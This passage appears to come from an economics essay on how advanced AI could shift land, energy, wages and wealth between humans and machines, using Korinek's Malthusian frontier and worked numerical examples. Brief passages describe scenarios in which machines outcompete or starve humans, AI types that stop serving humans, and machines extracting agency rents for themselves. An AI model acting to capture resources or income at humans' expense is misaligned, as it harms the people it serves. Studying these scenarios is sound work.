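Here T is the fixed factor, which we can call land. L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. The exponent α is the share of output that goes to landowners in a competitive market. The formula adds human and machine labour together, so a machine that is four times as productive as a human can replace exactly four humans.

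Both populations hold steady when each individual gets its upkeep and this uses up all the output:

s_h × L_h + s_m × L_m = Y.

Many combinations of humans and machines satisfy this equation. Korinek's "dynamic Malthusian frontier" consists of the efficient ones, where the economy cannot support more of one without supporting fewer of the other. He calls the end with the most humans the "human maximum". Every human on the frontier gets exactly s_h, so the frontier shows how many people the economy can support, but not how comfortable a smaller population could be.

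### When machines make room for more humans

A machine helps to support more humans if it adds more to output than its own upkeep. Suppose that there are no machines at first, that humans own one unit of land between them, and that their numbers have grown until output per human equals upkeep. Then

(A_h × L_h)^(1−α) = s_h × L_h, and therefore (A_h × L_h)^(−α) = s_h/A_h.

The marginal product of the first machine is (1−α) × A_m × (A_h × L_h)^(−α). Substituting from the previous line gives (1−α) × A_m × s_h/A_h. This exceeds the machine's upkeep, s_m, when

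(1−α) × A_m/s_m > A_h/s_h.

The ratios A_m/s_m and A_h/s_h measure productivity per unit of upkeep. The machine's ratio has to be higher than the human's because the humans live on everything their labour and land produce, while the machine has to cover its upkeep from what it adds on land already in use.

The slides illustrate the threshold with diagrams but give no numbers. As an example, suppose α = 0.5, there is one unit of land, and human productivity, human upkeep and machine upkeep all equal 1. Without machines, the human population is 1, which could stand for a billion people. Machines raise the human population only if their productivity is above 2.

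| Machine productivity | Humans at the human maximum | Machines at the human maximum | Human wage (upkeep = 1) | Machines if there are no humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 100 | 25.25 | 24.75 | 0.01 | 100 |

A machine with a productivity of 1.5 does more work than a human but adds only 0.75 units of output, while its upkeep is 1. Humans would have to make up the difference, and each of the first few machines would replace about half a human. At a productivity of 4, the first machine adds 2 units, which is 1 more than its upkeep. Humans then do best with 0.67 machines, since any more would add less than their upkeep.

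The less weight land has, the smaller the productivity advantage machines need before they help to support more humans. According to Trammell and Korinek, natural resources receive less than 5% of output today. If land's weight, α, were 0.05, machines would need to be about 5% more productive than humans per unit of upkeep.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar divide. In its model, AI agents absorb resources that could otherwise go to human consumption or reinvestment. Measured output can rise sharply because agents trade, write code and file lawsuits in enormous quantities, even while the amount left for humans shrinks. The model also has a stable regime, in which output grows fast enough to sustain the agents and support much higher human consumption. In either model, we have to subtract the machines' upkeep from total output to tell whether they benefit humans.

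### Who owns the land

In the table, whenever there are machines at the human maximum, the wage equals the upkeep of the machine labour that could replace one human, as in Hanson's model. With machines 100 times as productive, this wage is 1% of human upkeep. The economy still supports 25 times as many humans as before, because they also collect the land rent, which makes up 99% of their income.

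Korinek therefore interprets each position on the frontier as a division of property. At the human maximum, machines earn only their upkeep, and humans receive their own wages and all the rent. This could mean that humans own the machines, or that the machines are "emancipated but broke". Towards the other end, machines own more of the land and the rent supports more machines. The next table shows some positions for a machine productivity of 4.

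| Human share of the land | Humans | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 56% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 29% | 0.58 | 2.92 |
| 0% | 0 | 4.00 |

In this example, humans need to own 56% of the land to support as many people as they would without machines. With machines 100 times as productive, they need only 2%, because the same land earns far more rent, and there are then 98 machines for every human. In both cases, humans without land die out because their wages don't cover their upkeep. The total number of humans and machines the land can support depends on productivity, and the human share depends on who owns the land.

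Humans might lose income to machines even if they legally owned all the land. Korinek mentions agency rents, the extra income a manager can extract because the owner cannot supervise every decision. A sufficiently intelligent machine might extract such income and spend it on itself. But a government could tax landowners to support people who own no land. Korinek (2018) points out in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity* that a tax on a factor in fixed supply does not distort the economy, since landowners, for example, cannot respond by producing less land.

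A more recent paper, *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (Qian and Liu, 2025), divides a fixed stock of resources between 770 million Chinese workers and a growing number of AI agents. The model leaves out upkeep and ownership. It holds the human population constant and sets the agents' share by assumption, at 5% in the version where agents produce independently. Qian and Liu conclude that agents can greatly increase total output.

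From their formula and parameter values, we can also calculate that output would be highest with a share of roughly 80%. In the fifth year of the simulation, total output would then be about 60% higher than with a 5% share, but human output would fall by about half. The workers survive this because nothing in the model can reduce their number. Halving their output could be disastrous for those near subsistence if they lived only on what they produced, but they would be much richer if they owned the agents.

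### An economy without human customers

At the machine end of Korinek's frontier, there are no humans. With a machine productivity of 4, the economy produces four times as much as humans did on their own, and the machines use all of it. Korinek uses this case to argue that an economy doesn't need human consumers to provide demand.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes how demand could collapse. If most people cannot afford what firms produce, and the few who can already have everything they want, firms will cut production and investment. Imas also cites a model by Benzell and colleagues in which automation lowers wages, people save less, and the capital stock shrinks.

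The two economists disagree less than they seem to, because they assume different buyers. Imas's firms ultimately sell to humans, who can reach a point where they want no more. Korinek's machines spend their income on upkeep and on more machines, so there is always a use for another unit of output. Some owners who wanted ever larger companies would be enough to create that kind of demand, even if the machines wanted nothing. We therefore cannot rely on human poverty to slow the growth of machines.

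In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) sees early signs of machine demand in today's economy. He classifies American spending in the second quarter of 2018 by who absorbs it. Human consumption was 68% of gross domestic product, government spending 17%, and investment, which he counts as absorption by machines, 18%. (The total exceeds 100% because the country imported more than it exported.) He thinks the figure for machines is much too low, since firms record most of their spending on AI as running costs.

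It could also be too high, because investment includes new houses, and most of the machines that firms bought in 2018 made things for people. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how much machines take from humans. Korinek's other signs include rising pay for programmers and rising land prices in Silicon Valley. These fit his model, but well-paid humans competing for a limited number of homes would push up land prices too.

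### The long-run result and its exceptions

Korinek then assumes that machine productivity keeps growing in the long run. He finds that the human wage and human numbers both fall towards zero, unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- Humans remain at the human maximum, which means that machines have no property rights.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed factors required to produce what humans consume.
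- Human labour is essential for making something that machines cannot do without.

In the numerical example, permanent human ownership protects the size of the human population but not wages. If machine productivity rises from 100 to 10,000, the maximum human population rises from about 25 to about 2,500, while the wage falls from 1% of upkeep to 0.01%.

In this example, the human population can grow even if humans own only a small share of the land. A constant 2% supports about 1 human when machine productivity is 100, and about 99 when it is 10,000. Human numbers fall only if the human share of the land shrinks faster than machine productivity grows. If the share halved every time productivity doubled, human numbers would stay roughly the same. This matters because a permanent ban on machine property would be hard to enforce, whereas humans might keep a small share even if machines could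 own land.

Relying on humans and machines to need different inputs is a less promising defence. Humans could largely do without the silicon and aluminium that machines need, but both need energy and land. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Robots greatly outnumber humans, who have no economic or political power, and most humans eventually starve.

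Machines could take land that humans need for food if those humans were poor, though this is a scenario, not a forecast. Suppose a field earns $1,000 a year growing wheat, and a solar company offers $3,000 a year for it. Farmers would switch to solar power, and food would become scarcer and more expensive until the remaining fields earned as much from wheat as from panels. People with enough income would pay more and keep eating, but those without it would lose their food because the land was being used to power machines.

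The scenario also assumes that machines have no cheap alternative to the land humans use. If a desert site costs the solar company only $200 a year more to use, the company will pay at most $200 a year for the field, and the farmer will keep growing wheat. Humans and machines can therefore compete for the same land without much harm to humans, as long as machines have a cheap alternative. Korinek's condition is stricter because it requires that machines place no value at all on the inputs humans need.

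Human labour protects humans today because machines cannot yet build and maintain their own chip factories and power stations without it. But this protection may not last. Restrepo's argument about essential work applies here too. If a shortage of human workers held back the whole machine economy, replacing them would become extremely valuable. The protection would last only if human labour remained essential however much anyone was willing to spend on automating it.

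Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, study this kind of dependence in a model of two linked populations. AI systems can use their resources to copy themselves or use some of them to serve humans. Occasionally a shock, such as a hardware failure, hits every system of the same type at once, and humans may then help to restore those that served them. Serving humans therefore insures against such shocks, and natural selection can favour AI types that do it some of the time.

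This may not be enough for humans to survive. In the model, the human population would grow without AI. AI systems that serve humans raise its growth rate, and systems that serve only themselves lower it. These effects get stronger as AI systems become more numerous relative to humans. If the two kinds of system have equally strong effects, and those effects can grow without limit, at least half the systems must serve humans in the long run for humans to survive.

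Lo and Zhao's formula shows how far selection could fall short of this. If a shock has a 2% chance of occurring in each generation of AI systems, serving humans uses 10% of a system's resources, and humans restore only the systems that served them, then selection favours helping at most 20% of the time. Once the systems can restore themselves at least about a fifth as well as humans can restore them, selection favours not helping at all.

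If AI systems cannot restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population is less able to restore them, and later shocks reduce the number of AI systems. Lo and Zhao find that AI then cannot drive humans to extinction, even if it does not help them enough for the human population to grow. These figures are assumptions, not estimates, but they show that Korinek's third condition could fail gradually, well before machines became completely independent.

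### How human numbers could fall without starvation

Korinek and Stiglitz expect competition to develop in stages. Machines are becoming more productive and cheaper to make, since the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. Human biology hardly changes, so raising a child takes about as much food and space as it ever did.

At first, land and energy become only slightly more expensive, and humans have little use for most of the scarce inputs that machines need. Humanity as a whole benefits from trading with productive machines. People who supply something the machines need, such as programming skills, do especially well, although others may already be losing income.

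Later, there are so many machines that they compete fiercely for land and energy. *The Economics of Transformative AI* similarly suggests that computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper relative to other things, while energy, food and housing become more expensive. A worker might then own better electronics than any earlier generation did but be unable to afford a second bedroom.

Competition for housing can make workers worse off even if production needs no fixed input. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of a city with its economic activity in the centre. Rich landowners may take the best homes there, and workers may have to live at the edge and commute for longer, even though their wages still buy as many manufactured goods as before.

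Human numbers could then fall without anyone starving. Couples might decide to have fewer children because they cannot afford to give more of them the space, education and prospects they want for them. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. If women had 1.5 on average, each generation would be about 71% as large as the last, and 8 billion people would become fewer than 300 million after ten generations.

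Machines could plausibly shrink the human population by pricing people out of land and energy, but this would be difficult to recognise. Birth rates are already below replacement in many countries whose people are richer than their grandparents were, so a falling population would not show that machines were the cause. Stronger evidence would be that people were having fewer children than they wanted because of housing and energy costs, and that those costs had risen because data centres and other machines were using more land and power.

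### How soon resources could run short

Natural resources seem unlikely to limit machines soon. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. The rare-earth metals in electronic equipment are spread widely through the earth's crust, so we can get more if we have the energy to mine and refine them.

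But a factor of 5,000 does not last long if growth is fast enough. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) assumes that energy demand grows by 2% a year without AI and by 15% with it. Demand would take about 430 years to grow 5,000-fold at 2%, and about 61 years at 15%. Korinek and Stiglitz put our current use five times higher, at about 0.1% of the sunlight the earth receives, but at 15% growth this would bring the limit forward by only about a dozen years. The 15% is an assumption, and demand would probably slow long before machines captured all the sunlight, but the objection still depends on the growth rate.

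Machines might also find new resources. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* calls collecting solar power in space the "obvious next step", and Korinek and Stiglitz accept that AI might overcome one limit after another. They add that if land became the main constraint, inventors would have a strong incentive to find ways to produce more with less of it. Such progress could delay competition for a very long time, but it could not support exponential growth forever. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space that machines can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth would eventually exceed that.

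Wages could fall before any hard limit arrived, because a resource can become more expensive while plenty of it remains. Trammell and Korinek work out when wages fall in a model where land receives a fixed share of output and only machines improve. If land's share is 5%, human wages fall when the elasticity of substitution between machine and human labour is above 20, and rise when it is below 20. An elasticity of 20 means the two are extremely close substitutes, with firms using 20% more machine labour per human when its cost relative to human labour falls by 1%. Korinek's model assumes perfect substitution, which is the worst case for wages.

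The fixed 5% share is also questionable over long periods. If we set α to 0.05 in Korinek's formula and make machines four times as productive as humans, output at the human maximum is about 100 billion times what it was without machines. Such an economy seems unlikely to still pay only 5% of its income for land and energy. Trammell and Korinek find that if production cannot easily make do with less of a fixed resource, that resource eventually halts growth and its owners receive nearly all of the income. The current 5% share is therefore good evidence that resources are not yet a serious constraint, but we can't infer much from it about who would get the income from a vastly larger economy.

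### If humans do not multiply when they get richer

The frontier assumes that humans have more children whenever they have more than upkeep, and for the last two centuries this has mostly been wrong. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that people have chosen to limit their families, so that higher productivity has raised living standards instead of merely raising numbers. In his 2019 talk, Korinek treats the Malthusian assumption as one of several options and considers it most relevant to less developed countries. His version of it there is

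N′ = min(1, x/s) × (1 + n) × N,

where N is the human population now, N′ is the population in the next period, x is income per person, s is upkeep, and n is the normal growth rate. While income covers upkeep, the population grows at the normal rate, however rich people become. If income falls short, the population shrinks in proportion to the shortfall.

This greatly changes the example for humans who own land. Suppose n is zero, machines are 100 times as productive as humans, and a human population of 1 owns everything. The population stays at 1 and its members each have about 25 times their upkeep, instead of growing to 25.25 and living on bare upkeep. They could lose most of their land and still live comfortably.

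The new rule does not change the danger for people who own nothing. If their wages covered only 1% of their upkeep and they received no gifts or transfers, their population would fall by 99% in a single period.

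## What changes when capability is cheap to improve?

How many humans the land can support depends partly on how much more productive machines are than humans, which is an input to Korinek's model. In practice, someone has to pay for each improvement, and improving a million copies of a program can cost far less than improving a million human bodies.

### One upgrade, many copies

Developers pay once to improve software and can then update every copy for almost nothing. Suppose a developer spends $1 million on an upgrade for a digital mind, and a medical treatment with the same benefit costs $1,000 per human.

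| Number of minds | Digital upgrade, cost per mind | Human upgrade, cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 million | $1 | $1,000 |
| 1 billion | $0.001 | $1,000 |

For a million digital minds and a million humans, the digital upgrade costs $1 million in total and the human one costs $1 billion. A medical treatment also has development costs that can be spread over more patients, but its price can't fall below the cost of treating one more patient.

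This difference matters most for small improvements. An upgrade worth $50 to each mind pays for itself once there are more than 20,000 copies, but nobody would pay $1,000 to give it to one human. Developers can therefore make many small changes to software that would never be worth making to humans. Together, a hundred upgrades that each raise productivity by 1% multiply it by 2.7.

Shulman and Bostrom give two reasons why improving the balance of pleasure and pain may cost more in humans than in new digital minds. Brain surgery and finely adjusted drugs may be expensive or impossible for some time, and radical changes to a human psyche could destroy someone's identity or other things we value about being human. The second reason also applies to existing digital minds, but not to newly designed ones, because they have no earlier identity to lose.

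Some digital upgrades add to the cost of every copy. If a better mind needs twice as much hardware, someone has to buy the extra hardware for each copy. Thinking faster, one of Shulman and Bostrom's nine paths, works this way. Humans can also share the cost of software they use as a tool. A better translation program, for example, can serve everyone who has a phone. Humans are therefore at the greatest disadvantage when an upgrade means changing the body or brain.

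### Who gets the upgrade

We can see how access to upgrades affects wages by returning to the economy with 100 plots of land, 100 humans and 100 machines, where output is the square root of the product of land and labour. Every worker earns 0.35 units, which equals a machine's upkeep. Suppose an upgrade makes whoever receives it four times as productive, without changing anyone's upkeep. At first there are still 100 machines. Later, investors build more until each machine again earns only its upkeep.

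| Who gets the upgrade | Human wage at first | Human wage after machines multiply | Human wages as a share of output, at first and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.35 | 25%, 25% |
| Everyone | 0.71 | 0.35 | 25%, 6% |
| Machines only | 0.22 | 0.09 | 10%, 2% |
| Machines and ten rich humans | 0.22 (enhanced: 0.87) | 0.09 (enhanced: 0.35) | 12%, 2% |

If upgrades are cheap for everyone, a human can earn as much as a machine. Human wages double at first, and humans keep their share of output. But investors can still build machines much faster than parents can raise children. Once there are 700 machines, human wages have fallen back to their starting level and make up only 6% of output.

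If upgrades are cheap only for machines, the human wage falls by more than a third at once and eventually by three-quarters. If a few rich humans also get the upgrade, they earn four times as much as other humans. The others are no better off than if only machines had been upgraded.

Landowners gain in all three cases, because land rent eventually rises from 71 units to 283. If the 100 humans own the land equally, each ends up with about 2.9 units even when only machines improve, up from about 1.1. Who gets the upgrade therefore matters much more to people who live on wages than to people who own land.

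It also matters to a planner who wants the greatest total welfare. Suppose the upgrade adds one unit of welfare to each recipient instead of raising productivity. With $1 million and the prices above, the planner could upgrade either 1,000 humans or every copy of the digital mind. It would choose the digital minds if there were more than 1,000 copies and the humans if there were fewer. As in the earlier fixed-population example, adding a constant to digital minds' welfare wouldn't be a reason to give them more energy afterwards.

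### When enhancement depends on wealth

Korinek and Stiglitz consider a future in which people can buy greater intelligence by merging with machines. They point out that human intelligence varies little compared with the gap between humans and the next most intelligent species. If intelligence depended on ability to pay, the richest people might become orders of magnitude more productive than everyone else. They would have a strong incentive to keep buying upgrades, because other rich people could otherwise overtake them.

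Everyone else would have to rely on technology in the public domain. Suppose each enhancement becomes free to copy 20 years after its invention. If the best technology improves by 10% a year, it is always about seven times as good as the best free technology. If it improves by 30% a year, it is about 190 times as good. People who use the free technology still become more capable every year, but this may not help them much in a market where the best competitor wins most of the income.

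Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that sufficiently enhanced humans could become, in effect, a separate species of artificially intelligent agents. They mean this in an economic sense, since enhanced humans would compete with ordinary humans for land and energy as machines do. They mention the historian Yuval Harari's names for the two classes, "the gods" and "the useless".

Whether we count enhanced humans as human can greatly change the share of resources that humans appear to receive. Suppose the ten enhanced humans in the example own all the land. After the machines have multiplied, humans receive 52% of all income if we include those ten, but only 1.4% if we count just the other ninety. Humans could therefore receive a large share of income while almost all of them are poor.

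How wide the gap becomes depends on how quickly new technology gets cheap. AI that people use as a tool has become cheap fast. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied prices and usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to models from many companies. They found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold. This doesn't show that implants would become cheap, because a surgeon would still have to operate on each person.

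Korinek and Stiglitz compare enhancement to healthcare, which some countries treat as a basic right and others allocate more by ability to pay. They note that life expectancy is two-thirds higher in the richest countries than in the least developed ones, and they want policymakers to equalise access to enhancement before a similar gap opens. Equal access would prevent a division between enhanced and ordinary humans, but as the example shows, machines could still outnumber both.

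### Newer digital minds replace older ones

Cheap improvement can also hurt digital minds, because it makes older ones obsolete sooner. A fully developed replacement is available immediately, whereas humans, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, need nine months to produce a baby. They add that wages equal to the upkeep cost of the newest machines may be too low to support either humans or obsolete digital minds.

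Suppose a computer uses $1 of electricity an hour. An older digital mind earns $3 an hour on it, and a newer one could earn $6. After electricity, the older mind can pay the computer's owner at most $2 an hour, and the newer one $5. The older mind works as well as it ever did and still earns more than its electricity costs, but it will lose its hardware unless it owns the computer or someone subsidises it. The upgrade here moves resources from one digital mind to another, and humans may lose nothing.

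An upgrade might save the older mind if it kept that mind's memories and character, but installing a newer version with a different design would replace one mind with another.

Today's AI models already lose their customers quickly. According to Demirer and colleagues, the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed that February. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model drew customers mainly from earlier versions. These figures aren't evidence that the models have minds. Losing customers also doesn't have to mean deletion, because a company can store a model cheaply without running it. For a digital mind, being stored would be closer to a coma than to death, if someone eventually switched it back on.

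### Why cheaper capability need not use more resources

As AI gets better and cheaper, it could absorb less of the world's resources, because customers could get everything they want done and still spend less than before. Whether spending rises or falls depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant ε, a tenfold fall in price multiplies purchases by 10^ε and spending by 10^(ε−1), so spending rises only if ε is greater than 1.

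| Elasticity of demand | Purchases after a tenfold price fall | Spending after a tenfold price fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as high | About a third |
| 1 | 10 times as high | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as high | About three times as high |

In the Jevons paradox, greater efficiency leads people to use more of a resource in total. William Stanley Jevons described it for coal in 1865. The paradox occurs only when elasticity is above 1.

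Spending is an imperfect guide to land and energy use, which also depends on why the price fell. If the price fell because each task now needs a tenth of the electricity, total electricity use changes in the same proportion as spending, falling to a third at an elasticity of 0.5. If it fell only because sellers accepted lower profits, each task needs as much electricity as before, so electricity use rises with purchases in every row.

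To estimate the elasticity, Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sold access to the same openly available model at different prices. A 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more use. But some of that increase came from customers switching sellers, so the elasticity for the whole market should be smaller. They conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. It remains possible over several years, because businesses take time to find uses for cheaper AI. Their estimate may also overstate how much customers care about price, since OpenRouter automatically sends some requests to cheaper sellers.

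Customers can also respond to lower prices by buying better models. The average price they paid per token, the small unit of text AI companies charge for, stayed roughly constant in 2025 while the models they chose became more capable. This varied by use, with programmers choosing some of the most capable models and people who wanted translations mostly using much weaker ones. When a weaker model is good enough, further progress mainly saves the customer money.

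All of this evidence comes from AI that serves human customers. The machines in Korinek's model spend all their income on upkeep and more machines, so their elasticity of demand for machines is exactly 1. If new machines fell to a tenth of their price, the existing machines would spend as much on them as before and get ten times as many.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. The largest figures come from tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed test score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did this for six benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models. It found that the price per token of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores it examined, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The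 fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI was less sure that those would continue.

A low price per token can mislead if a newer model needs many more tokens to reach an answer. For *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT therefore collected the prices of running whole benchmarks. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. They also point out that much of the recent progress on difficult benchmarks came from using more expensive models.

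Neither method can put a price on a capability before some model has it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that the spending needed to reach a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach that score. These figures therefore leave out the change from impossible to expensive, which may be the most important one for a worker.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) measured the whole market instead of its cheapest adequate models. Zhu combined thousands of list prices with estimates of each model's capability to calculate how the price per token changed for a given capability. That price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). An index that followed each model's own price fell by only 7% a year. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model, but they often release a better one at a similar price.

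The 40% figure is uncertain. The estimated annual fall ranged from 29% to 59%, depending on how Zhu treated errors in the capability estimates and whether the calculation included six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. Half of the total decline occurred in two months, when several cheap and capable models came out. From January to July 2026, prices didn't fall on Zhu's main measure.

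Prices halve every 16 months if they fall by 40% a year, and in less than four months if they fall tenfold a year. In Hanson's model, where machines set the human wage once they can do the work, the rate of decline could determine whether workers have years or only months to adjust. An employer who needs a job done to a fixed standard can choose the cheapest model that meets it, so estimates at a fixed score are more relevant to wages than a market-wide average.

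But this doesn't fully explain the disagreement. When Zhu followed only the cheapest models above a fixed level of capability, the price per token fell by 37% to 57% a year, still far more slowly than in the other estimates. The remaining difference probably comes from the choice of scores and the period covered, since Zhu measured these rates only from January 2025, while Epoch AI's figures include earlier years.

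To predict wages, we would ideally know the price of a completed task. Zhu reported a result on this in the first version of the paper but withdrew it in the revision. The revised data are consistent with either a rise or a fall in that price, largely because the number of tokens each model uses per task comes from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. Zhu cites a much more definite estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's figures can't be used to test that estimate because they cover only 14 of the 87 models it is based on.

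### Spending on chips is still rising

Cheaper computing has not reduced investment so far. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These figures imply that spending on AI chips has risen roughly 68% a year. The cost of training the most advanced models has grown even faster, at 3.5-fold a year.

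The boom began abruptly in the second quarter of 2023, when buyers spent $7.7 billion on AI chips, up from about $3.8 billion the quarter before, in 2025 dollars, according to Epoch AI's quarterly data. Total investment in AI is larger than chip spending because companies also pay for buildings, power supplies and research staff.

If lower prices were the only reason for the growth in chip sales, the elasticity of demand for computing power would be about 2.3. That is surely too high, because investors also bought more chips as models improved and as they came to expect larger profits. The chip figures don't contradict Demirer and colleagues, who studied how customers respond to prices from day to day, whereas companies buy chips to serve the demand they expect over several years. The rise in spending shows that AI has been drawing in more resources while getting cheaper, but it doesn't establish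 that lower prices were the cause.

### When AI systems improve AI systems

Improvements could become much cheaper if AI systems did the research themselves. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that this need not follow, because even fully automated research could slow down if new ideas became harder to find.

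They ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power. The central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers can reach the same capability with less computation. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three elasticities:

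- how much capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient
- how much effective research effort rises when capability increases by 1%
- how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort increases by 1%

Progress accelerates on its own only if the product of the three numbers is above 1. Suppose they are 0.5, 1 and 1.2, so their product is 0.6. An initial 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of about 2.5%. The loop increases the total gain from each outside improvement, but it can't keep progress accelerating without more of them. If the product were 1.2, each gain would be larger than the one before.

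Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to estimate how close the industry is to self-sustaining acceleration. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. According to Epoch AI, the best models gain about 14 points a year. At 9% a point, a year's progress makes researchers about 3.3 times as productive, but self-sustaining acceleration would require an increase of about seven times.

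The estimate is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out crossing the threshold in the near future, because the benefit per point seems to be growing. That growth could stop if research ran short of something AI systems can't supply, such as the chips needed to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments.

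Progress might also speed up only temporarily. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that process to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Further progress would then depend on the other process.

AI systems could also become extremely good at optimising algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change worked, without improving nearly as much at other jobs. Most human wages might then change little, even while AI research sped up dramatically.

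The loop that drives progress affects how resources are divided. Better algorithms can raise capability on existing hardware, so the algorithmic loop needs no additional land or energy. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an economic loop, in which more capable AI earns more money and its owners spend it on chips and data. They expect this loop to be slower across the whole economy, although individual AI companies already reinvest their revenue this way. The additional chips need electricity and space.

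## Can humans live on what they own?

When AI companies spend their revenue on more chips, the chips belong to the companies' shareholders. Humans who own shares, land or other property can therefore get richer even as their wages collapse. Whether they can live on what they own depends on how much they start with, how much they spend, and how expensive the things they need become.

### How much wealth can replace a wage

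Suppose wages have fallen to zero, savings earn 20% a year, and a household needs $15,000 a year to live. It can live indefinitely on the income from $75,000. A household with $100,000 earns $20,000 in the first year and reinvests the $5,000 it doesn't need, so it has about $230,000 after ten years and over $1 million after twenty. A household with $50,000 earns only $10,000 in the first year, so it has to spend some of its savings each year and runs out of money after six years.

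Modest differences in initial wealth can thus lead to opposite outcomes. A higher return lets people live on a smaller fortune. At a return of 5%, the household would need $300,000. But no return is high enough to support someone who owns nothing. About 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*.

What people own also matters. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel expect these homes to gain little value from automation, because an ordinary house doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy. Owning a home does protect a family from rising rents, so it can live on less income, but the family still has to pay for food and electricity.

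### How saving changes the human share

Now suppose that humans as a group have far more than they need to live on. They own half of all wealth, and the other half belongs to AI owners, which could be digital minds with property rights or companies that exist only to grow. Both groups earn 20% a year on their wealth. Humans spend 5% of theirs each year and the AI owners spend 1%, so human wealth grows by 15% a year and the AI owners' wealth by 19%.

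| Years | Human wealth (start = 1) | Human share of all wealth | Land that human wealth could buy (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 40% | 0.80 |
| 25 | 43 | 27% | 0.54 |
| 50 | 1,808 | 12% | 0.24 |
| 100 | 3.3 million | 1.8% | 0.04 |

The human share after t years is

1/(1 + e^(0.04t)),

where 0.04 is the gap between the two growth rates. The 20% return does not appear in the formula, so humans lose their share equally fast in a booming economy and a stagnant one. They would also lose it equally fast if both groups spent 1% of their wealth but humans earned 16% while the AI owners earned 20%. The table assumes that wealth compounds continuously. If both groups collected and spent their income once a year, humans would have about 15% of all wealth after 50 years, and about 1,080 times their initial wealth.

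Humans could stop the decline in their share of wealth by spending a smaller fraction of what they own. If they cut that fraction from 5% to 1% after 25 years, they would keep 27% of all wealth from then on and still spend more than eight times as much as at the start. The rich have historically saved more than the poor, so assuming that humans always spend 5% may be too pessimistic.

The calculation leaves out population growth, taxes, bad investments and, most importantly, the rising price of land. The last column assumes that land prices rise as fast as total wealth, as they roughly would if landowners kept receiving the same fraction of all income. After 50 years, humans would have 1,808 times as much money but could buy only about a quarter as much land as at the start. If the land and energy they needed for upkeep took a tenth of their budget at first, the same amounts would take 42%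 of it after 50 years and all of it after 74.

Humans' share of total wealth determines how much they can buy of anything in fixed supply, such as land. Their absolute wealth matters more for goods that machines can produce in any quantity. Humans who already own the land they live on would be much safer than those who have to rent or buy it.

### Why full automation could remove a check on inequality

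In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless something like a large war or a reckless heir interrupts it. The rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so their wealth grows faster. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, but that his argument will probably hold once the economy is fully automated.

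Trammell and Patel argue that the need for workers kept this process in check in the past. When there aren't enough hands to use all the hammers, hammers become less valuable and hands more valuable. With the square-root formula used earlier, quadrupling capital while the number of workers stays the same halves the return on each unit of capital and doubles wages. Total capital income therefore rises only as fast as total wages. Trammell and Patel think the historical effect was even stronger, so that faster accumulation reduced capital's share of income. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

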